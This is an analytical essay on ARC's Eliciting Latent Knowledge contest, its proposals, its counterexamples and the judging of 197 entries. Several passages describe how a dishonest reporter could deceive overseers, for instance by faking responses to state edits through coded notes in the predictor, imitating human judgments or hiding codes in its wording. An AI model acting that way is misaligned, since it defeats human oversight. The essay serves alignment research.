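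In the version that the Alignment Research Center described, a human questions the reporter about some situation and then supposes that the answer to one question $Q$ had been $A$ instead. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state $z$ that makes the reporter $R$ give that answer:

$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\,\{\, d(z,\tilde z) : R(\tilde z, Q) = A \,\}$$

Here $d$ could be the number of variables that differ. The predictor then recomputes everything downstream of the change. The reporter answers a range of questions about the result, and the human judges whether the answers are plausible.

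Suppose the diamond is safe and the human asks for a state in which it is not on the pedestal at two o'clock. With a direct translator, the smallest change moves the diamond in the variables that record its location. The predictor works forward from there, and the reporter says that the diamond is still missing at five past two. A human simulator reads only the footage, so the smallest change that alters its answer removes the diamond from the two o'clock frames. Nothing else in the predictor depends on those frames, so the footage for five past two still shows the diamond. The reporter therefore says that the diamond disappeared and came back within minutes.

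In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski added two conditions. The reporter has to know how to make the edit, but nobody tells it which hypothetical case it is in when it answers questions. It also has to answer each question separately, by examining the predictor. The humans know what they asked for and don't need to know how anyone could bring it about, so they can check answers about situations that no human operator could have staged.

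Demski did not treat the human view of cause and effect as the truth, since the whole aim is to learn things that people don't know. He proposed judging a reporter by how plausible its story is, averaged over the causal models $m$ that humans think possible:

$$\Omega(R) = \sum_m P(m)\,\mathrm{mismatch}(R, m)$$

A reporter whose story fits only the improbable models is probably a bad one.

He had first considered a simpler scheme that compares causal structure without any reporter. In a computer model of a hurricane, changing the air pressure at one point changes later values much as it would in the storm. One could search the predictor for computations that respond to changes in the same way. But a predictor also infers causes from their effects. If it infers a theft from a torn screen, the tear comes before the theft in the computation, although it came afterwards in the world. This seems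 to be a difficulty for ARC's version too, because editing out the theft and recomputing what follows could leave the tear in place with nothing to explain it. ARC said that the proposal makes most sense when the predictor literally does inference in a Bayes net.

### Faking the edit

ARC's first objection was that the right edit may be impossible to find. Finding it is much easier if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, but ARC had already argued, when objecting to reporters that read only fixed activations, that a predictor need not store facts in predictable places.

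The second objection is a reporter that fakes its response to the edit. It reads one part of the predictor, which ARC called the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter answers as a human simulator. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical case. It then gives the answers a human would give after seeing the footage and being told about that case, so its answers fit the human's story by design.

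The search for the smallest change will find this trick. If humans might ask for any of a million hypothetical cases, 20 binary variables are enough to identify one case, so the fake edit changes at most 20 variables. If the predictor has a node for every point in space, an honest edit has to change every node that the diamond occupies, which might be 5,000 nodes.

Demski had described the same failure himself, in which a reporter leaves notes in the predictor and later reads them. He also noticed that the bad reporter might be detectable because it always looks in the same place, whatever the question, while an honest one looks in different places for different questions. He asked whether someone could use this difference to repair the proposal.

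A repair along these lines would make faking harder without ruling it out. The reporter could write the note in many places and use a different copy for each kind of question. Editing a hundred copies of a 20-variable note takes at most 2,000 changes, fewer than the honest edit's 5,000, but with 300 copies the honest edit is smaller. The repair therefore depends on honest edits being fairly small, and the first objection is a reason to doubt that they always are.

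ARC did not say which part of this was new enough to earn Demski a prize. The third feature on its published list is nearly enough for a counterexample, since it allows a single human concept to depend on a fixed share of an enormous predictor. But an answer can depend on a billion variables and still flip when one of them changes, as in a close vote. The breaker therefore has to add the small and plausible assumption that an honest edit is larger than a note.

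### A reporter for every predictor

The chain of reporters is meant to address the counterexample to the complexity penalty, in which the direct translator's dictionary is longer than the human simulator. It uses predictors $M_1, \dots, M_N$ of gradually increasing strength, with a reporter $R_k$ for each. Training penalises the difference between each reporter and the next, rather than the complexity of the last reporter.

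For a weak enough predictor, translating may be the simplest way to answer, so $R_1$ may well be a direct translator. After that, each stage offers a choice between extending the dictionary and switching to human simulation. Let $\Delta_k$ be the length of the extension at stage $k$ and $h$ the length of a human simulator. The reporter stays honest as long as

$$\Delta_k < h \quad \text{at every stage},$$

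even if the whole dictionary, the sum of all the $\Delta_k$, is far longer than $h$. Suppose that the final dictionary takes 10 billion bits and the human simulator 100 million. A penalty on the final reporter alone would favour the simulator by a factor of a hundred. Spread evenly over 1,000 stages, the dictionary grows by 10 million bits at a time, and honesty is the cheaper choice at each stage.

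ARC linked this to an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small updates, while becoming dishonest would take a larger one. A series of this kind may be necessary anyway. Christiano and colleagues noted in a footnote that the vault's predictor might have to learn from a series of increasingly sophisticated plans, but they left the complications aside.

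ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting, which ARC called a mode. ARC illustrated this with the Game of Life world from the December report, where people think in terms of objects and rules of thumb, such as "an active patch emits a diagonally moving object on 2% of steps." A weak predictor might use the same objects, which would make translation easy. A stronger one might simulate individual cells, and there may be no obvious halfway point between the two methods.

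The predictor's forecasts can still change smoothly if it averages the two modes and at first gives the new one a weight of 0.1%. But the translator needs a whole new dictionary, with the exact cell pattern of every object, before it can translate anything from the new mode. If that takes 500 million bits, adding a human simulator for the new mode takes only a fifth as many. Dividing the training into more stages makes the weight rise more slowly, but it doesn't shorten the dictionary. ARC expected the result to be a reporter that translates some knowledge and imitates humans on the rest, depending on how the predictor represents it. Such a reporter could fail exactly where the stronger predictor knows more than the weaker one did.

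A builder might reply that the predictor would itself benefit from connecting the two modes. It could simulate most of the grid as objects and convert them to cells wherever it needs more detail, and the reporter could reuse this conversion. ARC answered that direct translation was already more complex than either mode in the cases it cared about. In those cases, it seemed easy "to further assume" that the predictor does better by using the same bits to improve the new mode, until that mode replaces the old one.

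This shows that the optimistic argument requires small changes in how the predictor represents the world, as well as in its forecasts. It doesn't show that models usually lose their honesty as they grow.

In *ELK Shard Theory*, Mini and Bousfield later extended the chain with ideas from shard theory, a hypothesis that training gives a model many separate drives, each active in certain contexts. They first train the reporter to be truthful, then try to keep it truthful as it scales up. A lasting drive towards truthfulness would help if the danger were that the reporter's aims change, but in ARC's case the reporter lacks a dictionary. The drive would have to lead it to build one, or at least to admit that it can't answer.

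Other entrants instead built a series of increasingly careful evaluators, as a reader had suggested under the contest post. They met the same objection, that the reporter might only learn to imitate a very good evaluator. One refinement labels each answer with the evaluator's number, so the reporter must also reproduce the early evaluators' mistakes. ARC thought the reporter would then model the process that produced the data. If the series had 50 evaluators and someone asked for the answer of evaluator 1,000,000, the most likely explanation of that number might be a clerical error, and the answer would be useless.

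### Handing work to a model of human reasoning

In the strategy that ARC listed without a winner, the predictor saves work by consulting an AI that reasons with human concepts, and the reporter translates in both directions.

Entries that rewarded the reporter for helping an auxiliary model had to choose a task for that model, but here the task is the forecast itself. This changes how the predictor works, which normally counted against an entry because of the added computation. If honest translation saved computation, that might offset the addition.

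ARC's counterexample was the false description mentioned earlier, of a room with a computer in the corner that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. Suppose the other AI can use a billion operations on each forecast. An honest description of the vault might save the predictor only 300 million operations, because much of what the other AI infers is of no use to it. If the false description gets the other AI to use 900 million on the calculation, training favours that description. According to ARC, this holds if the predictor and reporter are free to choose the calculation and the other AI spends nearly all its time on it.

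A builder could attack the first condition by having humans reject strange descriptions. The breaker would then need false rooms that look plausible and still contain the right calculation. ARC had made a similar assumption about codes hidden in a consistent world, and considered it substantive.

### Whether the breaker had to assume more

The builder–breaker method gives a rough way to recognise progress. Christiano and colleagues did not expect their penalties to succeed, but hoped to "narrow the set of situations" in which training prefers a bad reporter. Let $D_s$ be the set of situations in which strategy $s$ can fail. If each strategy improves on the one before, then

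$$D_{s_1} \supset D_{s_2} \supset D_{s_3} \supset \cdots$$

and the breaker has to assume more in every round.

The December data strategies roughly follow this pattern. The baseline fails if an ordinary observer would miss the tampering. When operators provide the labels, the tampering has to exploit something missing from the human Bayes net. Once AI assistants extend that net, the tampering has to exploit something the assistants can't teach people while staying competitive. To defeat imitative generalization, the breaker needs a case where the best Bayes net contains none of the familiar concepts.

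The penalties fit the pattern less well. A dictionary can be long but quick to use, or short but slow, so the situations that defeat the complexity penalty don't contain those that defeat the time penalty. ARC built its list of nine features by adding one difficulty to another, and a world with all nine is a stronger assumption than any one of ARC's counterexamples needed.

The contest added little to that sequence, because ARC compared each entry with the same list, not with the other winners. A predictor that stores sentences defeats Sam Marks's continuity penalty, and a predictor that acquires a new mode defeats the chain of reporters, but neither of these assumptions includes the other. The award rule also selected for the trend, since ARC gave prizes where it thought the breaker needed extra assumptions. The winners' counterexamples would therefore contain such assumptions even if entrants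 had made no progress towards a solution.

The new assumptions were generally no more exotic than the earlier ones. December's breaker had used a predictor with ten trillion nodes, and Christiano's reply to outside proposals had used an army of tiny machines that imitate a cracked egg. A new mode of prediction is a much more ordinary assumption, and Christiano and colleagues expected that a realistic model "may have different kinds of models for different situations". Counterexamples that rely on faked edits or false descriptions need a strange reporter, but their predictor can be quite normal.

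Making a counterexample depend on an extra assumption lowers the chance of failure only to the extent that the assumption is doubtful. If the counterexample already needs a situation with a 10% chance, and the new assumption holds in nine out of ten such situations, the chance of failure falls only to 9%. ARC didn't try to estimate such figures, and wrote in its contest post that the situations it described "may or may not come up in practice".

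The counterexamples grew most clearly when a builder repeatedly repaired one idea. To defeat rewards for helping another AI, the breaker at first needed only a choice of wording, but after entrants added consistency checks, it needed worlds with room for a code. To defeat the chain of reporters, the breaker needed the predictor to have a new mode. Once the builder suggested that the predictor might translate between its modes, the breaker also had to assume that translating was a poor use of bits.

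Combining strategies would test the trend better than comparing separate entries. Christiano and colleagues thought that their penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, combined with other ways of rewarding consistency, might be a plausible attack on the full problem. The breaker would then have to describe one reporter that gets past both parts in the same situation.

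## Judging 197 entries

The Alignment Research Center had two researchers when it ran the contest, and it had to check every proposal against its list of counterexamples. Its published results show who won and how it sorted the entries, so readers can roughly estimate how strict it was.

### From the announcement to the results

When the contest opened, ARC planned to evaluate entries as they came in until the end of January, though it might stop earlier or later depending on how many arrived. One reader objected under the contest post that somebody could spend days on an idea and then find the contest closed. ARC later set a deadline of 15 February, but in practice it would accept anything that arrived before somebody checked the inbox the next morning.

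ARC judged the entries sent before 14 January separately, and those entrants had less than two weeks to submit. According to *ELK first round contest winners*, this round had 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and ARC awarded $70,000. Sam Marks received $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and the anonymous "P" received $10,000 each. Maria Shakhova received $5,000, and Hilton and Holly Mandel together received $5,000 for a joint proposal. ARC counted eight winners but listed only seven. The eighth may be Holden Karnofsky, whom ARC's rules barred from taking the money.

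Most entries came after the first round. In its final results, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported receiving 197 proposals and awarding $274,000, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. The honorable mentions were an addition, since ARC had offered new entrants no prize below $5,000 and had listed no honorable mentions in the first round.

### What the total includes

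The honorable mentions account for $24,000, leaving $250,000 for the 32 prizes. ARC didn't state whether the $250,000 includes the first round, but it almost certainly does. ARC introduced the figures as totals for a contest that ran from January to February, its list of winners repeats most of the first-round names, and the top of the range matches Marks's award.

The retroactive prizes are probably separate from the contest total. ARC had given four people a total of $11,000 for ideas that predated the contest, and two of those awards, $3,000 and $2,000, fit neither the range for prizes nor the fixed amount for honorable mentions. If they are separate, ARC spent about $285,000 altogether.

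The figures for later entries are the total minus the first round. The table is based on the assumptions that the first round had seven prizes, one for each line on ARC's list, and that ARC counted proposals the same way throughout.

| | Before 14 January | Later | Whole contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 30 | 167 | 197 |
| Prizes of $5,000 or more | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| Prizes as a share of proposals | 23% | 15% | 16% |
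| Prize money | $70,000 | $180,000 | $250,000 |
| Mean prize | $10,000 | $7,200 | $7,813 |

If every award went to a different proposal, 56 of the 197 proposals (28%) earned money. The 56 awards averaged $4,893. These figures would shift slightly if the 32 prizes include Karnofsky's unpaid one, in which case the other 31 averaged $8,065.

Most of the later prizes must have been small. Twenty-five prizes at the $5,000 minimum total $125,000, which leaves only $55,000 for raising any above the minimum. If ARC awarded multiples of $5,000, as it did in the first round, at most eleven later winners got more than the minimum.

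No entry won the top award of $50,000, and ARC didn't explain why. It reported that several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but that most explored approaches it had also considered. This overlap probably explains much of the result, since an entrant who independently arrived at one of ARC's own ideas could not win the top prize, however good the entry was.

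### How a staff of two got through them

Much of the judging happened before ARC opened an entry, because entrants could test their own ideas against the nine features in the published list of counterexamples and drop the ones that failed. For each entry it received, ARC needed only to find a feature that defeated it, which is much quicker than working out from scratch whether a training method is sound.

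ARC also screened ideas by email, replying to rough outlines with one of a handful of standard verdicts. An engineer with about seven years in machine learning commented on *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that he had thought of two strategies in two hours but didn't want to waste ARC's time with them. Ajeya Cotra told him to send a few bullet points, and Mark Xu confirmed that ARC wanted to see them. For full entries, ARC gave entrants a document template and asked for permission to comment, so it could ask questions in the margin.

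A short verdict could settle an idea that looked new. The reader who had suggested rewarding the predictor for using human concepts also sent ARC a proposal called the "mini-model". The AI would have to build a second model, too small to outwit its human supervisors, and would be scored in training by how well the small model did the same forecasting and answering. The reader hoped that a direct translator could compress what it had already built, while a human simulator would struggle to fit an imitation of human reasoning into so little space. ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered this. It gave no details, but the case where the human's net is far simpler than the predictor's seems to be enough, because the small model would then have room to imitate a human but not to hold what the predictor knows.

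ARC organised its results by counterexample, and the families it described cover about 90% of the submissions, or roughly 177 entries. Its headings list 17 strategies, so each objection applied to about ten entries on average. Once ARC had an objection to a family, judging another entry in it mostly meant checking whether the entry had a feature that avoided the objection. Among entries that rewarded usefulness to another AI, those with consistency checks avoided the objection and won a prize instead of an honorable mention.

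This worked because many entrants proposed similar ideas. ARC wrote that it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be." Sixteen of the winning entries rewarded usefulness to another AI. Even if ARC paid nothing for the two from members of its board, it spent at least $75,000 on versions of this one idea. The similar entries were easy to judge, but the money was poorly spent if the aim was to collect different ideas. It was better spent on ARC's other aim, finding people who could do this kind of research, since sixteen people or teams had independently found a strategy that beat the list.

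Sorting entries by family makes it easier to overlook what is particular to each one. The entrant who argued that hidden codes could not help his reversed reporter had a point, because ARC had been looking at another of his submissions. Outsiders can't tell how often something similar happened, because ARC encouraged entrants to post their own entries but didn't publish them itself.

### Proposals with no winner

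ARC ended its results with seven further strategies, for which it named no winners.

| Strategy | ARC's objection |
|---|---|
| Train on a series of ever better evaluators | The reporter may learn to imitate a very good evaluator who can still be fooled |
| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Realistic simulations are too hard to build, and honesty in them may not carry over to the real world |
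| Hide parts of the input at random | A human simulator can give the best answer under uncertainty |
| Reward answers that help a human | The human simulator's answers help a human more |
| Train many reporters and require agreement | This helps only if some of them already translate honestly |
| Give the human AI assistants | The reporter can imitate the assisted human |
| Add sensors or make them harder to corrupt | ARC is interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering |

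Simulation is attractive because it provides reliable labels. Whoever builds a simulated vault knows where the diamond is, even when the simulated camera shows otherwise. But a predictor trained only in simulation would probably make worse real-world predictions than a competitor's. If the developer trained it on both simulated and real data, the reporter could translate honestly in the simulation and imitate humans elsewhere. ARC saw no clear reason why progress in machine learning would solve this. Better models could learn to simulate the world, but finding out what the simulator knows is the original problem.

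Some entrants hid parts of the input to make the human simulator's task harder. Suppose that a clue in the footage reveals the theft, and training sometimes removes it from what the predictor sees. The simulator then has to guess whether the human saw the clue. ARC replied with a simulator that weighs the possibilities and accounts for the fact that humans label only cases in which they feel confident. Guessing at missing footage is harder than reading it, but every predictor that works from incomplete footage has the same difficulty, so hiding input doesn't favour the direct translator.

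Requiring agreement has a similar weakness. If training tends to produce one kind of human simulator, those simulators will agree, and the rare honest reporter will disagree. Christiano and colleagues had suggested rejecting a plan if any reporter in a large group reported tampering, so a single honest reporter could be enough. ARC thought that getting even one into the group would provide most of the benefit.

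For entries involving AI assistants, ARC relied on its definition of the human simulator as a reporter that imitates the end result of a long process in which AI helps humans train another AI, which helps them train the next. Such a simulator might be too slow or complicated to be a threat, or might even answer every question correctly. ARC wanted a new argument for why it would be complicated and how that would matter in predicting the training data, but the entries apparently didn't supply one.

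After the results came out, an entrant asked about a category that seemed to be missing, in which a person trains many reporters and then picks an honest one by inspection. The reply was that ARC would more or less declare victory if a human could look at two reporters and tell which was the direct translator, but that nobody had explained how. Another reader pointed out that a method precise enough to pick the honest reporter could usually serve as a penalty during training too, so the category largely overlaps with the others. Someone else replied that choosing afterwards still has one advantage, because training then doesn't reward a reporter for being deceptive.

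The entrant had proposed feeding random inputs to all the reporters and looking for outliers, reasoning that honest reporters would be rare and behave differently. This would work if all the human simulators behaved alike. But there are exponentially many ways to alter a simulator so that it behaves oddly on strange inputs, and the reply was that each of these altered simulators is more likely to turn up than all the honest reporters together. Nearly all the outliers would therefore be odd simulators. The entrant came to see the approach as a dead end.

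### The hours behind an entry

Several commenters on *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* estimated how much work an entry would take. Cotra, who had spent about 100 hours co-writing the original report, guessed that she would have needed 10 hours to read it properly and another 10 to turn an idea into an algorithm with a counterexample. She gave herself a 50% chance of a $5,000 prize, or $125 an hour, not counting the chance of a larger prize. She said her case was unusual, partly because she often talked to Christiano.

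Xu would consider people with a degree in mathematics or computer science and no background in alignment a pretty good fit for alignment research if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours. He divided that time equally between reading, clearing up confusions and inventing. For someone who had already thought a lot about alignment, his estimate was two to eight hours, and he expected many existing researchers to need less than an hour. He added that someone who took longer could still be a good researcher.

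The reported times are close to these guesses. Rohin Shah, who had a strong background in alignment, read for about five hours and then took one more hour to come up with the idea of predicting hypothetical sensors, though he hadn't checked it against every counterexample. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours. Ben West, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism who had never done technical safety research, took a week off. He found a solution that handled the objections to the penalties in ARC's report but failed against "a very analogous breaker", and he felt he had done most of his learning in the first three days.

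If 20 to 30 hours was typical, the 197 entries took roughly 4,000 to 6,000 hours, or two to three years of full-time work for one person. The average payout of $1,391 per entry would then be $46 to $70 an hour. These estimates are rough because the people who commented were probably better prepared than most entrants, and many entries may have taken only an evening. At one hour per entry, judging would have taken ARC about five working weeks.

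### Errors, conflicts and shared credit

ARC acknowledged that in judging so quickly it had made many fuzzy judgment calls, applied slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and "no doubt made plenty of mistakes". It apologised for the mistakes but said it did not have time to correct them. It also warned that failing to win "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal", since many interesting entries hadn't met the condition for a prize.

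ARC didn't say which half it had judged more strictly. Early entrants won more often and won larger sums, which suggests that the later standard was harsher, but the evidence is weak. If the first 30 proposals had been only as likely to win as the later ones, they would still have won seven or more prizes about 15% of the time. The early entrants may also have been better prepared. If all 24 honorable mentions went to later entries, 29% of those entries earned a prize or a mention, a larger share than among the early ones.

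ARC reported in *ELK first round contest winners* that it would have paid Karnofsky $15,000 but could not because he sat on its board. Carl Shulman, the other board member among the winners, presumably could not be paid either. Karnofsky had disclosed his board seat in a footnote when he urged others to enter. He had also read a draft of the original report and asked questions that led to clarifications, which gave him an advantage over most entrants. Withholding the money dealt with the most obvious conflict, but ARC was still judging the work of someone who helped to oversee it, and it did not mention hiding entrants' names from the judges.

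The rules didn't cover ideas that owed something to another person. In a comment under *ELK first round contest winners*, David Dalrymple, who had received $5,000 retroactively, estimated that he would have been about half as likely to think of his idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Viteri, so he suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of the prize.

He got the 25% from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what several people achieve together. It considers every order in which they could have joined and averages what each one adds on arrival. Set the value of the idea to 1 if both men contribute, to ½ if Dalrymple works alone, and to 0 if there is only Viteri's comment. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first and ½ if he comes second, so his share is

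$$\varphi_{\text{Viteri}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

That is $1,250 of the $5,000, and Dalrymple believed that ARC had paid it to Viteri.

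## What the test rewards and what it misses

Two people could judge 197 entries because a single failure case was enough to decide each one. Critics and defenders of this kind of test disagree about how much such a verdict is worth, and whether searching for single failures helps or hinders researchers in finding good ideas.

### The case for stopping at one failure

A breaker can usually describe a failure in a paragraph. An entrant who learns, for example, that the reporter could hide a code in its wording can start on a repair the same day. Before estimating how often a training method fails, the breaker and entrant would have to agree on what neural networks learn and how that changes as the networks grow.

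Abram Demski, who had won a prize for his proposal to edit the predictor's state, defended the method in a September 2022 post. He sees the builder and the breaker as cooperating to find a plan that holds up, with the builder mainly guarding against throwing away a good idea and the breaker against trusting a bad one. Demski wants the breaker to look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker offers only a fiddly technical objection, Demski takes that as a good sign for the plan, since a breaker who could show that the whole plan was hopeless should have done so. By this measure, the entries that compressed the predictor's state did well, because ARC's objection to them relied on an ideal code that training might never find.

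The game also taught people the problem. The Alignment Research Center advertised worst-case ELK as a good way to "get into ARC's headspace", and an entrant who later reviewed the December report wrote that most of its value had come from seeing the builder and breaker at work. People in Berkeley held weekend retreats on ELK in early 2022. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. A friend of the reviewer came to Berkeley to work on it, stayed, and later became a research resident at Anthropic, though she might have ended up there anyway. The reviewer also had some sympathy with the complaint that so much shared effort reduced independent thinking. ARC was surprised by how many entrants converged on the same ideas, which could be a sign of less independent thinking or of a problem with only a few obvious lines of attack.

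The test let ARC pay for progress that nobody could have proved, because ARC could see when an entry got past the objections that had stopped its own attempts. The value of this depends on how well those objections identify bad proposals.

### What surviving an attack is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of proposals are sound, meaning that they would never produce a dishonest reporter, and that a breaker finds a flaw in 90% of the others. Let $p$ be the share of sound proposals and $d$ the breaker's chance of finding a flaw in an unsound one. A sound proposal always survives, so Bayes' rule gives

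$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{survives}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}.$$

Out of 10,000 proposals, the 100 sound ones survive, along with 990 of the 9,900 unsound ones. A survivor therefore has about a 9% chance of being sound. The table repeats this calculation for breakers of different skill.

| Chance that the breaker finds a flaw | Unsound proposals that survive | Chance that a survivor is sound |
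|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 2% |
| 90% | 990 | 9% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 91% |

If a breaker catches nine flaws in ten, people should be hardly more confident in a proposal that the breaker fails to break. The last few percentage points of the catch rate matter far more than the first ninety, and nobody knows how good ARC's breakers were.

Christiano hoped that years of failed attacks would make up for the lack of a proof. More attacks help only if later breakers notice flaws that earlier ones missed. Two breakers who each find 90% of flaws will together find 99% if their mistakes are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same flaws.

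Winning an ELK prize was weaker evidence that a strategy was sound than surviving in the table. An entry had to get past only the objections ARC had already published, while a survivor in the table has faced a breaker who was free to invent new ones. About 16% of the entries won prizes. Suppose that 1% of entries are sound and that every sound entry wins. Out of 10,000 entries like these, 1,624 would win, including the 100 sound ones, so a winner would have a 6% chance of being sound. But ARC then attacked the winners afresh and described a counterexample to each winning family. Suppose it finds a convincing counterexample to 90% of unsound winners and, by mistake, to 5% of sound ones. About 1,372 unsound winners and 5 sound ones would then have a counterexample against them, so the chance that one of these is sound would be below 0.4%. With these numbers, a prize-winning strategy published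 with a counterexample is less likely to be sound than an entry nobody has examined. The prize was still evidence of the entrant's skill, and it showed that ARC's list of objections had a gap.

### False acceptances and false rejections

Whether ARC wrongly accepted or rejected an entry depends on what the prize was supposed to pick out. Under the announced rule, ARC wrongly accepted an entry if it won although the published list already defeated it. This may include the simplest entries that counted variables, since the third published feature seems to defeat them. ARC wrongly rejected an entry if it lost although nothing on the list defeated it. ARC may have done this to the entries it answered with a disguised human simulator, because the list doesn't mention disguises.

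ARC intentionally gave nearly all the awards to strategies that do not work in every case. For someone looking for methods that would usually work, the test mostly erred by rejecting proposals that could be useful. Training in simulation, requiring several reporters to agree and adding sensors won nothing, though each might well catch some tampering in a real system.

The two errors also have different consequences. A false acceptance cost ARC at least $5,000, but readers learned of the flaw at once because the results post included the counterexample. A false rejection could lead to the loss of an idea if its inventor gave up on it, and ARC did not plan to correct its mistakes.

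### A test that ignores probability

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, had already separated several reasons for assuming the worst in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). One is that somebody is working against you. If an AI is looking for a harmful action that ten human checkers will miss, it doesn't help that such actions are rare, because the AI is searching for them. Gradient descent isn't working against you in this way, so if half of the models that training might find are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Shlegeris concluded that when training selects the model, one should ask how common bad models are, not just whether they exist.

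This looks like a direct objection to ARC's rule, under which a breaker only has to show that training could find a bad reporter. Shlegeris also gives a reason for assuming the worst that fits ARC much better. Researchers may want a solution that holds in as many situations as possible, and a method built for pessimistic assumptions will also work under milder ones. Someone who assumes the worst for this reason can agree that the situation is far-fetched and still want to solve it. Mary Phuong, who later won an ELK prize, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the worlds where they do. ARC's rule answers the second question. Demski made a related point about readers who take a breaker's statements as predictions. Researchers who point out that an AI *might* learn to manipulate its reward signal can sound confident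 that it will.

The SmartVault example gives a further reason for at least some of this strictness. Training chooses the reporter, but a search chooses the plans the reporter has to judge. Suppose the reporter wrongly calls one plan in a million safe. People picking plans at random might never encounter such a plan, but a search through 10 million plans would encounter about ten, and these might rank highest because a perfectly faked video can look better than a real room. The worst case is therefore the right standard for the situations a reporter faces. It is harder to defend for the question of which reporter training finds, but ARC applied it to both.

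The rule also doesn't rank broken proposals. A proposal that fails in a thousandth of plausible worlds counts as broken, as does one that fails in half of them. The entrant who reviewed the December report would have preferred to rank strategies by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment, for example by judging that one raises the chance of a direct translator by 2%. The reviewer also asked what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution.

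ARC had given part of an answer in the December report, where Christiano and colleagues said they would train many reporters with different penalties. A reader of an early draft found it hard to see why combining penalties should keep raising the odds of success. Suppose each of three penalties has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail 12.5% of the time, but if one cause makes them all fail together, the figure stays at 50%. A counterexample can show that such a common cause is possible but not how probable it is, which anyone deciding whether to rely on the combination needs to know. ARC thought its research would help in practice even if solving the worst case proved impossible, mostly by suggesting algorithms and difficulties to feed into a messier process.

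Shlegeris gives another reason to care about probability, which is that effort is worth most where it can change the result. Suppose the chance $P$ of a good outcome rises with progress on alignment along a logistic (S-shaped) curve, whose slope is proportional to $P(1-P)$. This product is 0.25 when $P$ is 50% and 0.0099 when $P$ is 1% or 99%, so the same small amount of progress does about 25 times as much good in the first case. Someone who thinks the world is fairly safe should therefore plan for worse worlds than they expect, but not for hopeless ones. ARC's list combined nine difficulties in a single situation, and ARC did not consider how close to hopeless that situation was.

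In Demski's version of the game, the builder can argue that a conclusion is probable rather than certain, and can answer an unlikely counterexample by stating the assumption that rules it out. He also suggested measuring a plan's strength by the number of assumptions that can fail before all the arguments for it fail. If a plan has three arguments, each relying on a different pair of three assumptions, one argument still holds when any one assumption fails, so the plan's strength is 1. This measure could rank plans that survive, but not those that don't. Demski also warned that people can inflate such a number by accepting weak arguments.

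### Ideas the game could not reward

The requirement that a strategy be competitive excluded some methods outright. A reader under the contest post asked ARC to name a strategy that it believed would solve ELK and that failed only because it needed too many resources. Such an example would show what escaping the counterexamples looks like, and an inefficient solution can often be made more efficient. The reply suggested training the AI to predict what humans would predict, but such an AI never becomes much better than its human teachers. ARC knew of no way to get honesty while keeping superhuman ability, even by using far more resources. It thought a method whose only flaw was needing a great deal of computation would probably be most of the way to a solution. Another reader asked whether ELK counted as solved if resources were unlimited, since ARC had rejected AI assistants because they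 needed too many. ARC guessed that assistants would fail anyway, though the counterexamples "get weirder". If ARC is right, dropping the requirement would have let in few real solutions, but it might have let in useful steps.

Methods that depend on future progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, did worse. One reader proposed giving an AI a higher score if people doing "digital neuroscience" would find its workings easier to probe. Christiano answered that if the score rewards interesting findings, the AI will grow neurons designed to look interesting. He agreed that the idea might work with good enough neuroscientists or definitions, but it would then depend mostly on progress nobody had made yet. If the proposal relied on the neuroscientists to come up with something clever, the counterexample would be that "they don't think of anything clever." If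 it relied on a concrete definition, any available at the time would be easy to defeat.

That is a fair reason not to pay $5,000 for the proposal, since it contains no method to test. But it is a poor guide to where researchers should spend their time, because a proposal that depends on future discoveries always fails the counterexample test, however promising it is.

Commenting on Demski's post, another alignment researcher made the more general objection that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space." The critic's example was an agent rewarded for approaching diamonds but not other objects. A breaker will point out that the agent may learn to care about the reward process and manipulate it. A builder who accepts this drops ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) and designs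 something complicated. But the critic argued that a network that has so far learned only by predicting data and imitating people may have a concept of diamonds and no detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would then strengthen the diamond concept, and a motive to please the training process might never form. The critic admitted that this could be wrong, and wanted people to find out which training conditions make it true, for instance by looking inside a small agent before and after the rewards begin.

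Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument or run the experiment, and should return to abandoned ideas when the others get stuck. He thought that if people treat each counterexample as final, the fault may lie in how they play the game. The critic accepted that the complaint was about how people usually play it. They still disagreed about experiments. Demski doubted that observing present systems reveals much about far more capable ones, and compared it to guessing what lies beyond a hill by studying the near side.

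ARC ran the contest the way the critic disliked. A counterexample ended an entry's chances, and an argument about what training tends to find counted only if it was compelling. This matters because the baseline strategy may work. A commenter in another discussion noted that many problems with discouraging worst-case results are easy on typical inputs, and another added that ordinary training might produce the direct translator by default. Real networks will be messier than ARC's stories, but Christiano argued in *My research methodology* that this is unlikely to save a method. A bigger and messier model is more likely to have *some* part with a desirable property, such as a neuron that people can understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. This is persuasive against methods that need the whole model to be well behaved, but a reporter that answers questions about diamonds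 needs only the parts that concern diamonds.

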